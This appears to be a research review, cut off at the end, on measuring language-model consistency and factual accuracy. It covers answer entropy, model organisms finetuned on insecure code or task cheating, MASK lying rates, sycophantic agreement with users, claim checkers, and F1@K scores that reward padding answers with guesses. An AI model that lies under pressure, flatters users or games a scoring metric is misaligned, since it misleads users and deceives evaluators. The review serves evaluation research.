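Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both causes with 175 short questions that have only one sensible reading and either high stakes or a clear-cut answer. In one, a user who has had four beers asks whether it's fine to drive home. Others ask the model which tools it has, or what it would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. The model can reason first and answer however it likes. Refusing every time counts as one position.

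The researchers call two answers incompatible if "no single agent could sincerely stand behind both". This covers conflicting advice, values and self-descriptions as well as conflicting factual claims. They collected 20 answers to each question from each model. A grader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the answers side by side and sorted them into groups of compatible answers. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the groups.

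Sixteen chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including small and older ones, had an average entropy of 0.06 nats, or 1.06 effective positions. A question with one dissenting answer in 20 has an entropy of 0.20 nats, so a model would average 0.06 if about three in ten questions had one dissenting answer each and the rest had none. Depending on the model, positions never changed on 71% to 94% of questions.

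The researchers also tested models further trained on a narrow set of examples, such as code with hidden security flaws. Safety researchers use these "model organisms" to study how misaligned AI might behave. All of them were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and their average entropy was 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher than the original model's. The model trained on insecure code averaged 0.89, slightly more than the 0.80 for the split of 14, 4 and 2. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. Another model, whose training examples matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

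Such results make it hard to say that a model organism has one persona or goal. But the two least consistent models, trained on insecure code and on cheating at tasks, had also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so some of their inconsistency may come from damage to their general abilities. Other finetuned models were inconsistent without losing points. Adding reasoning to the training examples reduced the entropy of three models by 0.16 to 0.33 nats but didn't return it to normal. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data did return it to normal for two models trained on politically slanted economics answers, though the researchers ran only a few such trials.

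### How far to trust the grader and the questions

Graham and colleagues tested their grader in four ways:

- They repeated the grading three times with the answers in a different order. The groupings had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.90, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more similarity than chance.
- A much smaller grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the first on whether a set contained more than one position in 92% of cases.
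- On 87 artificial sets with known groups, the main grader made no mistakes, even when only one answer in 20 differed.
- A program that grouped answers by their embeddings also split 95% of the sets that the grader had split.

The last check is weak because the embedding program found an average of 6.3 groups per set, compared with the grader's 1.5, so it would separate nearly any answers that the grader separated. None of the checks compared the grader with human judgments of real answers. Both graders also come from Anthropic, which made six of the 16 chat models.

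The researchers also designed the test so that a model scores badly only if its contradictions are glaring. They tell the grader in its prompt that most models are broadly consistent and that it must not "manufacture contradictions". They state that a low score doesn't certify a model as coherent. They chose the questions by their own judgment, and what they consider clear-cut largely matches what companies train chat models to say, which gives ordinary chat models an advantage. A low score shows that a model gives stable answers to questions of this kind, but the model may still contradict itself about obscure facts or in long tasks.

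In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues varied the prompt. They asked 20 mostly factual questions, such as whether goldfish have three-second memories, in a neutral form and in two other forms, for example with the offer of a tip or with a threat. Each form got 20 answers, so the researchers could separate the effect of the prompt from random variation. If $G$ is the group an answer belongs to and $V$ is the form of the prompt, the total entropy has two parts:

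$$H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G \mid V)$$

$H(G \mid V)$ is the average entropy within each form of the prompt, and $I(G;V)$ is the extra entropy that appears when the answers to all forms are pooled. Suppose a model always answers 1911 to a neutral prompt and always answers 1910 to a threatening one. With equal numbers of answers to the two forms, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it due to the change of prompt. If the model instead splits its answers evenly between the two years under both forms, the total is still 0.69 nats, but none of it is due to the change of prompt.

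The chat models' averages were below 0.08 nats, while the model trained on insecure code averaged 0.54. Where answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was among repeated answers to the same wording of the prompt. An auditor who collected only one answer per wording would have wrongly attributed much of that variation to the changes in wording.

### Whether larger models are less coherent

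A study from earlier in 2026 seems to point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They used tasks with a known right answer, usually with at least 30 samples per question, and split the error into two parts. Bias comes from a model's typical answer being wrong, and variance from its answers differing from one another. Their measure is

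$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A score of 0 means that the model always makes the same errors, and 1 means that all its errors are inconsistent.

In the Qwen3 family of open models, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the researchers call that trend noisy. They found a clearer link with reasoning length. When they split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning, the longer group had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

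Graham and colleagues object that the measure depends on which answer is correct. When each sample is a single multiple-choice answer, they show that error-incoherence is roughly

$$\frac{1 - p_m}{1 - p_g}$$

where $p_m$ is the share of samples that give the model's most common answer and $p_g$ the share that give the correct one. For the split of 14, 4 and 2, the result is 1 if the 14 are correct, about 0.38 if the four are correct, and 0.30 if all 20 are wrong. The entropy is 0.80 in every case.

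Over a whole test, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. It can therefore rise as a model improves. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. On five of them it always gives the same wrong answer, and on the other five it is right six times out of ten. It makes 70 errors, and 20 of them differ from its usual answer, so it scores 0.29. A larger model always gets the first five questions right and gets the others right eight times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer only ten times, half as often as the small model, but those are its only errors, so it scores 1.

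Graham and colleagues used four other measures, including entropy and pairwise disagreement, to reanalyse the raw data from the multiple-choice tests. In all three families of open models, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, even on the hardest fifth of the questions.

The two sides are answering different questions. On the evidence so far, larger models change their answers less often, at least on multiple-choice tests. The errors they still make may be more random, which is what Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. These researchers acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors and have a higher incoherence score. But their conclusion that larger models are often "more incoherent" would mislead readers who take it to mean that these models contradict themselves more. This objection is weaker against the finding about long reasoning, because if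 two groups of answers are equally accurate, the group with the higher score does vary more.

### Answers under pressure

Some models give up a correct answer when a user hints at a different one. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, chatted with models about 1,000 popular films and then asked the question in the title. They estimated that about 12% of the films mention Hitler. GPT-5 answered that there was such a scene in 46% of the films, and in 68% once the user had repeated the suggestion. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 8% and 9%. Both are below the estimated 12%, so it may have denied some real references.

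These figures show false agreement but not inconsistency, because nobody had asked the models neutrally whether the films mentioned Hitler. Dutta and colleagues fixed this in a second test by having each model write true and false statements about a film and later judge them without seeing its own labels. The models' definite verdicts matched their labels 92% to 99% of the time. A user then presented the false statements as fact. Claude resisted them best, GPT and Grok did moderately well, and Gemini and DeepSeek often agreed with them.

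The MASK benchmark from Ren and colleagues uses a similar comparison to test honesty. For a mismatch between the statement under pressure and the neutral answers to count as a lie, the neutral answers must be stable and the scenario must imply an intent to deceive. Three other conditions must also hold:

- **The model commits itself to the statement.** The grader treats a phrase like "some people say" as evasion, which doesn't count as a lie.
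- **Both answers concern the same proposition.** The grader turns each answer into a value for one fixed statement, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and ordinary code compares the two values.
- **The pressure has not changed the model's belief.** The researchers avoided prompts such as "new evidence suggests", which might persuade a model instead of tempting it to lie.

Stable neutral answers are weaker evidence of a belief than they seem, because a model can give the same answer three times by chance. Suppose it answers "1911" 80% of the time and "1910" otherwise. Its three neutral answers will agree about half the time, and when they do, the next answer still has a 21% chance of differing, even without pressure. MASK's two extra questions for yes-or-no facts reduce this risk, and models answer many factual questions more consistently than in this example. An auditor can measure the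 problem by drawing one more neutral answer and counting how often it differs from the supposed belief, since only mismatches beyond that rate are evidence of lying.

On MASK, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and xAI's Grok 2 in 63.0%. When the researchers repeated each pressure prompt ten times and counted it as a lie if any of the ten responses was one, Claude's rate rose to 42.1%. To check the method, they labelled 150 examples by hand, and 86.4% of these labels matched the automated ones. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had lied, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of clear cases. This second match is weaker evidence, since the model may have answered the factual question again and compared the results.

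The honesty score also favours models that know little, because it is the share of cases without a lie, including those where the model evades the question or has no stable belief. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of cases but was explicitly honest in only 13.9%. In the other 73% it evaded the question or had no stable belief. This accounts for part of the reported link between more training compute and less honesty. The link weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, and disappeared when they also counted a case as a lie if the model lied in any of ten attempts.

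### Stable answers that are fragile or false

A model that gives the same answer every time may still change it when the context changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after other agents in the conversation agreed on that name.

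They suspected that a fact is more secure if the model also knows related facts. For each question they therefore prepared about eight related ones, such as others about Viana's career, and calculated

$$S = \hat{p}(q^*) \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}(q_i)^{1/m}$$

where $\hat{p}(q^*)$ is the share of correct answers to the main question, and $\hat{p}(q_i)$ is the share for each of the $m$ related ones. If the main answer is always right, two of four related answers are always right and the other two are right half the time, the score is about 0.71. As written, the formula gives 0 if the model always fails a single related question, however well it does on the rest.

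The score predicted which answers would stay correct under interference. The researchers took only questions that the Qwen3 model had always answered correctly and added a single piece of interference from other agents. Accuracy fell by 17.6% for the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8% for the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed a similar gap. Asking the models to reconsider their answers nearly always helped, while step-by-step reasoning sometimes made things worse.

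The score measures knowledge of related facts as much as consistency, because it relies on someone supplying the right answers. Without those answers, an auditor can still check whether a model's related answers are consistent. For example, a model might always date Curie's chemistry prize to 1910 but say that it came eight years after her 1903 physics prize. The related question reveals a conflict that repeating the first question would not. But if the model answers "seven years", neither test detects the false date, because the two answers agree.

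Training a model to give more stable answers can make its false answers harder to correct. Xu and colleagues trained a model to keep newly learned facts when the context changed, and reduced the fragility of those facts by about 30%. They warn that the same method could make a model hold on to false information when someone shows it contrary evidence.

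## Judging whether a single claim is true

A model that always gives the wrong year, 1910, for Curie's chemistry prize passes every consistency test. To find the error, an auditor has to check the claim against a reference, such as an encyclopedia, and give it a verdict, such as "supported" or "contradicted".

### What a verdict compares

A verdict records whether the reference supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Wanner and colleagues illustrate the difference with "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street". Holmes never existed, so the sentence is false, but a checker that uses Arthur Conan Doyle's stories as its reference should mark it "supported". Such a checker follows a coherence theory of truth, which counts a statement as true if it fits a given set of statements, rather than a correspondence theory, which counts it as true if it matches reality.

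Auditors usually want to know whether a claim matches the world (correspondence), but they can only test whether it agrees with other statements (coherence). Wanner and colleagues compare a sentence that calls Allan Pinkerton a detective who worked in the United States with one that calls Sherlock Holmes a detective who worked in London. Neither sentence shows whether its detective was real. If both appeared in a history essay, a checker that searched the web might accept both, since a page about Holmes can describe his career without mentioning that he is fictional.

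### Answer keys, document sets and live search

| Reference | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | "1911", stored with the question | The key is wrong or out of date, or a correct answer has an unexpected form |
| Fixed set of documents | English Wikipedia on a certain day | True claims that the documents omit look unsupported, and errors in the documents pass |
| Live search | Google results | An unreliable page, or one about a namesake, confirms a false claim |

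An answer key covers only the questions its writers thought to ask. A key that gives the year of the chemistry prize can't be used to check Answer A's claim about Warsaw. A fixed set of documents covers more, and two auditors working a year apart can use the same evidence. Live search covers the most subjects and includes recent events, but its results change from day to day. Some of the pages it returns may also repeat the false claim being checked, perhaps because someone published a model's answer.

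SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, became the best-known example of checking by search. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, using FActScore's prompt with a short description of the task in front.
2. The model rewrites each claim to replace vague references.
3. It drops claims that aren't relevant to the question.
4. It sends five queries to Google for each remaining claim.
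5. It reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.

*VERISCORE* (2024), the paper behind the VeriScore extractor, criticises SAFE's steps before the search. The splitting prompt focuses on biographies, and SAFE's developers tested it only on biographies, although they applied it to questions on 38 topics. The VeriScore researchers also ran the extraction steps on five texts and read the claims that SAFE dropped. Of these, 42% were tautologies or not claims at all, but SAFE had also dropped some relevant claims, which would therefore go unchecked.

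*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) later measured how often SAFE's verdicts match people's. Three annotators with full internet access judged each fact, and the majority verdict counted as correct. SAFE's verdicts matched it on 84.5% of facts. Those of the researchers' own tool, BAFE, matched on 89.3% with only one search per fact. BAFE consults Wikipedia first and falls back on Google. SAFE's five searches often returned the same pages, and the researchers suspect that the extra material distracted the model.

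Whether 84.5% is good depends on how many of the facts were true. If 80% were, a checker that accepted every fact would agree with the annotators 80% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, which is on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. At that kappa, with 80% of the facts true, any two annotators would agree on about 93% of all the facts, so human disagreement alone could not account for SAFE's errors.

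### What to do with claims that nobody can verify

Most checkers use some version of these labels:

- Supported: the reference entails the claim.
- Contradicted: the claim and the reference can't both be true.
- Unverifiable: the reference does neither.

Some auditors add a label for conflicting evidence, when one part of the reference supports the claim and another contradicts it.

The treatment of unverifiable claims can decide which of two models looks better. Suppose each of two models makes 20 claims:

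| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 14 | 15 |
| Contradicted | 2 | 5 |
| Unverifiable | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 |
| Score if unverifiable counts as false | 70% | 75% |
| Score if unverifiable earns half a point | 80% | 75% |
| Score if the auditor excludes unverifiable claims | 87.5% | 75% |

Counting unverifiable claims as false makes sense when an answer should draw only on the reference, as in a document summary. With an open question, this rule penalizes true claims about obscure subjects. The penalty may be small in practice, since Min and colleagues rarely found support elsewhere for claims that Wikipedia didn't support. Excluding unverifiable claims has the worse side effect of letting a model, without lowering its score, invent details that no source mentions. Publishing all three counts is safest, because readers can then apply their own rule.

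Some tools distinguish the labels at first and then lose the distinction. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, check a response against a source document that they cut into passages of different lengths. For each claim, an NLI model finds the passage that supports it best and the passage that contradicts it most, and the claim's score is

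$$\max P(\text{entailment}) - \max P(\text{contradiction})$$

A claim that the document doesn't mention scores close to zero, while a contradicted claim scores well below zero. The tool combines the scores so that any claim at or below zero fails the whole response. A tiny change in the NLI model's output can therefore determine whether a response with an unmentioned claim passes. Suppose nine claims score 0.95 and the document doesn't mention the tenth. If the tenth scores +0.01, the response gets a hallucination score of 0.40, which is below the limit of 0.5, and passes. If the tenth scores −0.01, the response gets the maximum hallucination score of 1 and fails.

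### Rules for hard cases

Some claims are hard to judge even with a perfect reference, because it isn't clear how much the words commit the speaker to. Approximate numbers are the easiest of these to judge. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021), a proposal for standards that AI statements should meet, uses the example of "around 2pm". A reasonable rule is to allow as much error as the wording does. "Curie won the chemistry prize around 1910" is then true, while Answer B's "in 1910" is false. A round number is acceptable if the true figure rounds to it, so "1,200 people" is acceptable for a crowd of 1,187 but "1,150 people" is not.

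It helps to record the type of number before checking it. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) has annotators mark each quantity as accurate, estimated or obscured, and note words such as "approximately" and "up to". One of its examples mentions a grant of "up to NIS 4,000", which is a maximum, so a grant of NIS 3,000 wouldn't make the sentence false.

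Vague words have no exact boundary. Curie was 36 when she received the physics prize, so people could disagree about whether "Curie won her first Nobel Prize as a young woman" is true. Some philosophers count a vague sentence as true only if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line. By that rule, the sentence would be true if she had been 20 and false if she had been 80, but at 36 it is neither. An auditor can label such cases "borderline", or ask several graders and report how they split.

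Answer B's claim that Curie "was born in Poland" is true by today's borders but not by those of 1867, when Russia ruled Warsaw. The auditor should mark it as supported when it answers "Who was Marie Curie?", because many readers will have today's borders in mind. If the question was "Which state ruled Curie's birthplace when she was born?", the answer "Poland" is false. The auditor should write the rule down, because the same issue will come up for everyone born in a place whose borders have moved.

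Other claims are true only at a certain date. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that returns two guidelines for the same drug, one from 2015 recommending 50 mg and one from 2026 recommending 100 mg. The later guideline may have replaced the earlier one, someone may have planted a false update, or the evidence may be too weak to tell. The paper's tool accepts that the dose changed only if the documents show both which guideline came first and what event connects the two, such as a published revision. It multiplies the scores for these conditions, so a newer date alone isn't enough. If the tool accepts the change, it keeps both doses with their dates. If no explanation is strong enough, it leaves the conflict visible.

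The tool identified the right explanation with a macro-F1 of 79.1 on 2,400 test cases that Nie and colleagues built, compared with 72.2 for the best competing method. It can't recover the truth when all the retrieved pages contain the same false account. An auditor who checks old answers should also decide which date to judge each claim by, because "The recommended dose is 50 mg" may have been true when the model wrote it but false by the time the auditor looks it up.

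With disputed evidence, the auditor has to decide how much disagreement a claim can survive. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) gives graders a four-point scale:

1. Nothing counts against the claim's main point beyond what its wording already allows.
2. The contrary evidence is narrower, less direct or less consistent than the support.
3. The contrary evidence is as direct and broad as the support.
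4. The contrary evidence outweighs the support, or the question remains open.

An auditor who needs a simple verdict could accept claims at the first two levels, reject those that the evidence clearly weighs against, and mark the rest as disputed. The auditor would first have to split the scale's top level, which groups refuted claims with open questions.

A claim can also be true and still mislead. "The 2015 guideline recommends 50 mg" remains true in 2026, but it could harm a user who asks what dose to take now. *The Warrant Gap* uses the label "undercutter" for a similar failure, in which a passage supports the claim on its own but its context or a missing condition defeats it. The paper states that its method doesn't solve this problem, because the evidence may not include the passage that would reveal it. A misleading claim should therefore get two marks, "supported" for its content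 and a separate flag for its effect. The grader can assign the flag only after reading the user's question and the rest of the answer.

### Scoring "probably"

Words such as "often" and "usually" limit what a speaker claims about the world. "Exercise often improves sleep" doesn't conflict with a study in which exercise had no effect on some people's sleep. The *Claim Smoothing* rubric tells graders to treat such hedges as part of the claim. "Probably" instead expresses how confident the speaker is.

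Suppose a model writes that it will probably rain in Warsaw tomorrow. Every forecast agrees, but the day stays dry. An auditor could score the sentence in any of these ways:

| Reading of "It will probably rain" | Result |
|---|---|
| It will rain | False |
| The evidence favours rain | True |
| The probability of rain is 0.7 | A partial penalty |

The first reading is simple, but it does not reward caution. A model that hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones would score the same as one that gave the same answers without hedging.

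The second reading is closer to what people often mean, but the auditor has to decide whose evidence counts. "Curie probably won the chemistry prize in 1910" is false if the evidence includes an encyclopedia. If it includes only what was available to a model without web access, it is hard to tell whether the claim is true. Under this reading, "Curie probably won the chemistry prize in 1911" also counts as true, even though it is far too cautious.

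For the third reading, auditors can use the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts:

$$(q - o)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If "probably" means 0.7, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when the claim is true and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is false. Without the hedge, $q$ is 1, so the penalty is 0 when the claim is true and 1 when it is false.

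Over many claims, the score rewards hedges that match how often the claims are true. If 70% of a model's "probably" claims are true, the average penalty is 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the same claims without hedges. If 90% are true, the hedges raise the average penalty from 0.10 to 0.13.

### What number a hedge stands for

The Brier score requires a probability for each hedge, and people disagree on what those probabilities should be. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier studies into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. In that table, "very likely" is 0.85 and "possible" is 0.46. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses an older summary of 20 studies, in which "possible" averages only about 0.37 because some people take it to mean almost no chance and others almost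 50%. If a "possible" claim turns out to be true, the penalty is 0.29 using 0.46 and 0.40 using 0.37.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers than people for the other expressions, averaging about 51% for "possible". The researchers also asked each model for a word to describe a given number, then asked separately what number that word stood for. Most models gave roughly the original number, but a few did no better than chance.

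Whether a grading model judges a claim to be true can affect how it interprets the hedge. Petridis and colleagues cite a study by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same hedge a higher probability when they judged the statement true than when they didn't. People do this too, but much less. A grader rating the confidence of "Curie probably won the prize in 1911" may therefore be partly rating whether the date is correct. The auditor could avoid this by replacing the content with placeholders, as in "X probably did Y", before asking for the confidence rating.

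Graders should also distinguish how assertive a statement sounds from how probable it makes a claim. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a 0-to-1 scale for assertiveness, and its grading prompt places "probably not" above "unlikely". "Curie almost certainly didn't win in 1910" is very assertive, but it implies that the probability of a 1910 win is close to zero, so using the assertiveness rating as the probability in the Brier formula would give a meaningless score.

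The numbers that people attach to hedges may also be wrong for a particular model. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports how often answers from two systems, one built on a Qwen model and one on a Llama model, were correct after different hedges:

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| No hedge | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
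| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

The order is sensible, but the Qwen system's "likely" answers were wrong more often than right. If an auditor reads "likely" as 0.7, the average Brier penalty is 0.32 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama. Both are worse than the 0.25 a system would get by giving every claim a 50% chance. In 67% of its answers, the Qwen system also wrote no hedge for an auditor to interpret.

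Duan and colleagues instead fit the numbers to each model. Their method, VOCAL, uses a model's past answers to find the value for each expression that best predicts whether the answers were correct. These values help someone decide which answers to trust. They are the wrong choice for auditing how well a model informs its users, because a user who reads "likely" doesn't know that this model's "likely" means 42%. That audit should use the values people assign to the expressions and penalize the model for the difference.

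A hedge can also be compared with the model's own consistency. Eikema and colleagues define a model's confidence in a claim as the share of its sampled answers that don't contradict it, and score a response by

$$1 - \text{average}\,|\text{expressed confidence} - \text{confidence}|$$

The measure shows whether a model reports its own uncertainty faithfully, regardless of whether the claim is true. If 14 of 20 samples give 1911 and the rest contradict it, "probably 1911" gets a perfect score when "probably" is counted as 0.7 confidence. "Probably 1910" would score the same if 14 samples gave 1910 instead. On an averaged version of the measure, 0.5 means that a model's hedges are unrelated to its consistency. Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt on questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

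An auditor who doesn't want to choose a number can judge the claim without its hedge, record the hedge in a separate column, and publish the accuracy for each hedge, as *Don't Pick a Winner* does. Readers can then see whether claims marked "probably" were true more or less often than other claims.

### When true parts make a false whole

"Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is false, because she won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. A checker that looks for the person, the prize and the year separately could find all three in her biography and accept the claim. The same error can happen across documents, when each supports one part of the claim but they describe different events.

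*The Warrant Gap* measures how much accuracy this can cost. The researchers had small open models judge claims whole, then judge them part by part with a template of six fixed slots, such as who and when. A third method added a step called claim-conditioned re-scoring. After reaching a verdict from the slots, the model goes back to the evidence and looks for a passage that supports or contradicts the full claim. If it finds one, it changes the verdict to match. These are the accuracies on FEVER, a collection of short claims with evidence from Wikipedia:

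| Model | Whole claim | Separate parts | Parts, then re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 64.6% | 84.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 81.7% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 88.7% | 61.1% | 78.7% |

Gemma scored 27.6 points lower when it judged the parts of a claim separately. The researchers tested the three models on four collections of claims, and judging the parts separately was less accurate than judging the whole claim in ten of the 12 combinations of model and collection. Re-scoring recovered 53% of the accuracy lost in those ten.

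Most of the loss seems to come from the fixed slots. With claims split into a list of atomic claims instead, Gemma reached 93.3% on FEVER, better than with whole claims, and Qwen reached 87.2%. FEVER's claims are short and often leave little to split, so these results don't prove that splitting long sentences into atomic claims is safe.

A model that judges whole claims may cite evidence that doesn't support its verdict, and accuracy doesn't measure this. The researchers used an NLI model to check whether the passage cited for each "supported" verdict entails the claim. On one collection of claims with retrieved evidence, Llama was right 67.4% of the time when it judged whole claims, but the cited passage entailed the claim in only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts. Splitting claims into parts and re-scoring lowered accuracy to 53.8% but raised the share of "supported" verdicts with adequate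 evidence to 68.1%. An auditor who needs only a verdict may prefer judging whole claims, but one who has to show readers why a claim passed also needs the right evidence.

### How often graders and people get it wrong

People often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), annotators read answers from search engines that cite web pages. On a sample of 250 answers, pairs of annotators agreed 94.6% of the time on whether a statement needed verification, but only 82.0% of the time on whether a cited page supported it. The annotators had the page in front of them, so poor searching can't explain the lower figure. A grader that matches a single annotator much more than 82% of the time on such material may be copying that annotator's habits.

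Current graders do well on short, clean texts. Eikema and colleagues labelled 100 pairs of short answers by hand as contradictory or not, and OpenAI's GPT-5 matched 92% of the labels, with a margin of error of about five points. On another 100 answers, GPT-5's ratings of how confident each answer sounded had a rank correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Both results are only weak evidence of how well graders do on long documents or obscure subjects.

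A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a grader tends to accept false claims or reject true ones. *The Warrant Gap* tested its NLI model on 2,036 "supported" verdicts for which people had already picked out the relevant sentence. The model confirmed 79% of the correct verdicts and 5.6% of the incorrect ones, so most of its mistakes were rejections of correct verdicts. Of the verdicts it confirmed, 97.8% were correct.

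As with flagged contradictions, that last figure depends on the mix of cases. Here 76% of the verdicts were right to begin with. If only 20% had been right, the same grader's confirmations would have been correct about 78% of the time. A grader's confirmations can therefore be much less reliable on a bad model's answers than on a good model's. An auditor should measure both kinds of error on claims from the audit itself, and can then use the error rates to correct the total.

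### A standard of avoidable falsehood

A correct verdict of "false" does not show whether the model should have known better. People usually judge a false statement partly by the speaker's intent, but a machine's intent is hard to establish. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. They describe negligent falsehoods as a generalisation of lies that is easier to assess.

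To apply this standard, an evaluator first decides whether the statement is false, then whether the error was avoidable. Answer B's date of 1910 is false, and the error was avoidable because the right year is in any encyclopedia. If every available source had given 1910 until a historian found a letter that proved otherwise, the same sentence would have been false but not negligent. Under this standard, a fabricated quotation would also count as negligent, and no one would have to show that the model meant to deceive.

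It is hard to say what a system could feasibly have recognised, because the answer can depend on whether one compares the system with a careful person, with other AI systems of the time, or with the same system given more time or a search engine. As systems improve, errors that were once excusable become negligent, so an auditor who applies the standard to models from different years has to decide whether to judge them all by today's abilities.

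Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions that decide what is true and use them for censorship and propaganda. They suggest treating overconfident statements as negligent, and allowing sufficiently cautious ones, on questions that evaluators can't settle. For example, a model could say that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment only if it mentioned that this is disputed. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *truthful ai*, a reader objects that people also disagree about which statements are controversial. Partisans may see the other side's disagreement as bad faith and deny that a caveat is needed.

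*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that any truthfulness standard would in practice require credibility, meaning that statements convince the judges. The easiest way for a developer to meet the standard is then to train a model to say whatever convinces them, which may not be the truth. The post suggests calling such systems "credible AI", partly because the name might reduce misplaced trust. The objection also applies to automated graders. If a developer trains a model against a grader that accepts 5.6% of unsupported claims, the model may learn to make more of the kinds of claims that the grader wrongly accepts.

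## Combining verdicts into a score for a model

After a grader has judged every claim in a few hundred answers, the auditor has to combine the verdicts into a score. Two auditors who agree on every verdict can rank the same models differently if one counts claims and the other counts answers, or if only one penalizes short answers.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

A model can score well on factual precision by making a few safe claims, so many auditors combine it with factual recall. For an open question, nobody has a complete list of the facts that an answer should contain. *VERISCORE* therefore adopts a measure from the developers of SAFE, who replaced the list with a target number of supported claims, *K*. If an answer makes *N* claims and the reference supports *S* of them,

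$$P = \frac{S}{N} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low. It is 0 if the reference supports none of the claims. (The paper's printed formula for *S* also divides by *N*, so anyone who copies it will divide twice.)

With *K* set to 30, a long answer with more errors easily beats a short, careful one:

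| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Long | 24 of 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*N* + *K*). An extra claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short answer, the break-even chance is 22.5%, so a model could raise its F1@30 by adding guesses that are wrong three times out of four. Someone who trains a model to maximize F1@K should expect such guesses.

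### How arbitrary K is

*VERISCORE* sets *K* separately for each subject area, as the median number of claims in all the models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same measure but sets *K* to the median number of supported claims. If these medians are 30 and 20, switching from the first to the second raises the short answer's score from 0.45 to 0.60 and the long one's from 0.80 to 0.89. At *K* = 10, the short answer scores higher, at 0.90 to the long one's 0.89.

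*K* also depends on which models the auditor includes. Adding several long-winded models raises the median and lowers the scores of models whose answers haven't changed. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls *K* a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports precision and the number of supported claims. These numbers are easier to interpret, but they don't show how many claims a good answer needs.

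Another option is to penalize length directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for HealthBench, a set of health questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before the adjustment, the older GPT-5.5 led GPT-6 Astra 58.4 to 56.9. Afterwards, Astra led 58.3 to 56.5. The 2,000-character threshold and the size of the penalty are also choices, but OpenAI publishes both, along with the unadjusted scores.

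### Recall weighted by importance

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that nobody can tell from models' behaviour how many facts a good answer needs, because this depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. They build a list of expected facts for each question instead. Their program retrieves documents, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the subject. The program rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1, and in the simplest version adds the two to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is

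$$\frac{\text{total importance of the facts that the answer covers}}{\text{total importance of all the facts on the list}}$$

These invented ratings show the effect for the question "Who was Marie Curie?":

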